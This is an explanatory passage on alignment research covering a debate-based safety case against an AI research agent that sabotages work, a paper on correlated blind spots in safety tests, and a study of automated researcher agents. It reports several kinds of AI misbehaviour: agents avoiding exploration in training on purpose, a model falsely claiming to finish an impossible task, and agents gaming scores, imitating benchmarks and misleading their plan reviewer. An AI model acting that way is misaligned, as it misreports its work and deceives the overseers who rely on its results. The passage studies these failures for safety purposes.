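Irving later moved to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their safety. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four main premises:

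1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some mistakes.

For the first premise, the developer needs both a high score and some guarantee that the agent explored enough in training. An agent could deliberately avoid trying certain strategies so that training never rewarded them.

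The second premise depends on the rules of the debate. Obfuscated arguments would make it false, and prover-estimator debate is an attempt to prevent that. To support the third premise, the developer keeps training the agent by debate while it is in use, since new kinds of task might otherwise change its behaviour.

The fourth premise allows for training that makes the agent mostly rather than perfectly honest. A rate of one false report in a thousand may be acceptable if serious harm would take dozens of false reports, but not if a single one could lead the company to release a dangerous model. The sketch lists the research each premise still needs and doesn't claim that any existing system meets all four.

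A year later, Buhl, Pfau and Irving helped to write a more pessimistic paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). They argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of them were attempting sabotage. Developers can't safely release a system just to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they have to rely on indirect tests, and people make systematic mistakes when deciding what those tests imply.

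Combining the tests is difficult too. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing each of three tests. It will pass all three once in 1,000 tries if the tests are independent, but once in 10 if they all have the same blind spot. Treating the tests as independent in the second case understates the model's chance of passing all three by a factor of 100, even though the 10% figure for each test is correct. AI researchers with the same training are likely to share assumptions, which makes shared blind spots more common.

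Bowkis and colleagues say that recursive reward modelling and debate may not solve this, because neither has a good way to combine related evidence. They also expect AI mistakes to be harder to find than human ones, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Current models already misreport their work. The paper cites OpenAI figures showing that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples.

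### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026 a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme tried the third stage of OpenAI's 2022 plan on problems that are easier to score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

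1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results.
2. It proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it.
3. Another AI model checked the program for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions.
4. The program trained a small model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate evaluator scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the cycle began again.

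The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so an agent that closed 80% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 20% on the other scored 40% overall, and an agent that made no progress on even one of them scored zero overall.

| Test | Result | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
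| Ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models | The top method for each improved on the original model in a test that the agents had not seen | The selected models all followed instructions less well, and the check on general ability could miss drops of about 11 points |
| Comparison with 30 ideas from 28 human researchers | The agents' best method won on all seven problems for which people had proposed ideas, after 6.4 hours on average | People had up to eight hours but couldn't test or revise their ideas; the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts |
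| Starting the agents from a human idea | No improvement over letting the agents choose | Both groups of agents had read the same human research |
| Claude Sonnet 5 training an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 | A score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version | The score covers only these ten problems, and the early version had already had some alignment training |

The last result is the closest to the original plan, because a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. The work took about 60 hours and used only around 2,400 training examples. But the two models were close in ability, and the test was an automated audit, in which one AI model questions another. In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged these audits. An alignment problem that the models fail to recognise could therefore persist through every step.

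*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's version for Anthropic's blog, reports that a monitor also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the model reviewing its plan. Some attempts fell into more than one group. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from these attempts. The true number may be higher, because Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case and the agents were built on the same model. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

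People still chose the ten problems and the benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues see as a sensible division of labour. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people, so it can try far more methods once someone has defined success. The researchers picked these problems because benchmarks could score them. They name scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge as alignment tasks that are still hard to supervise.
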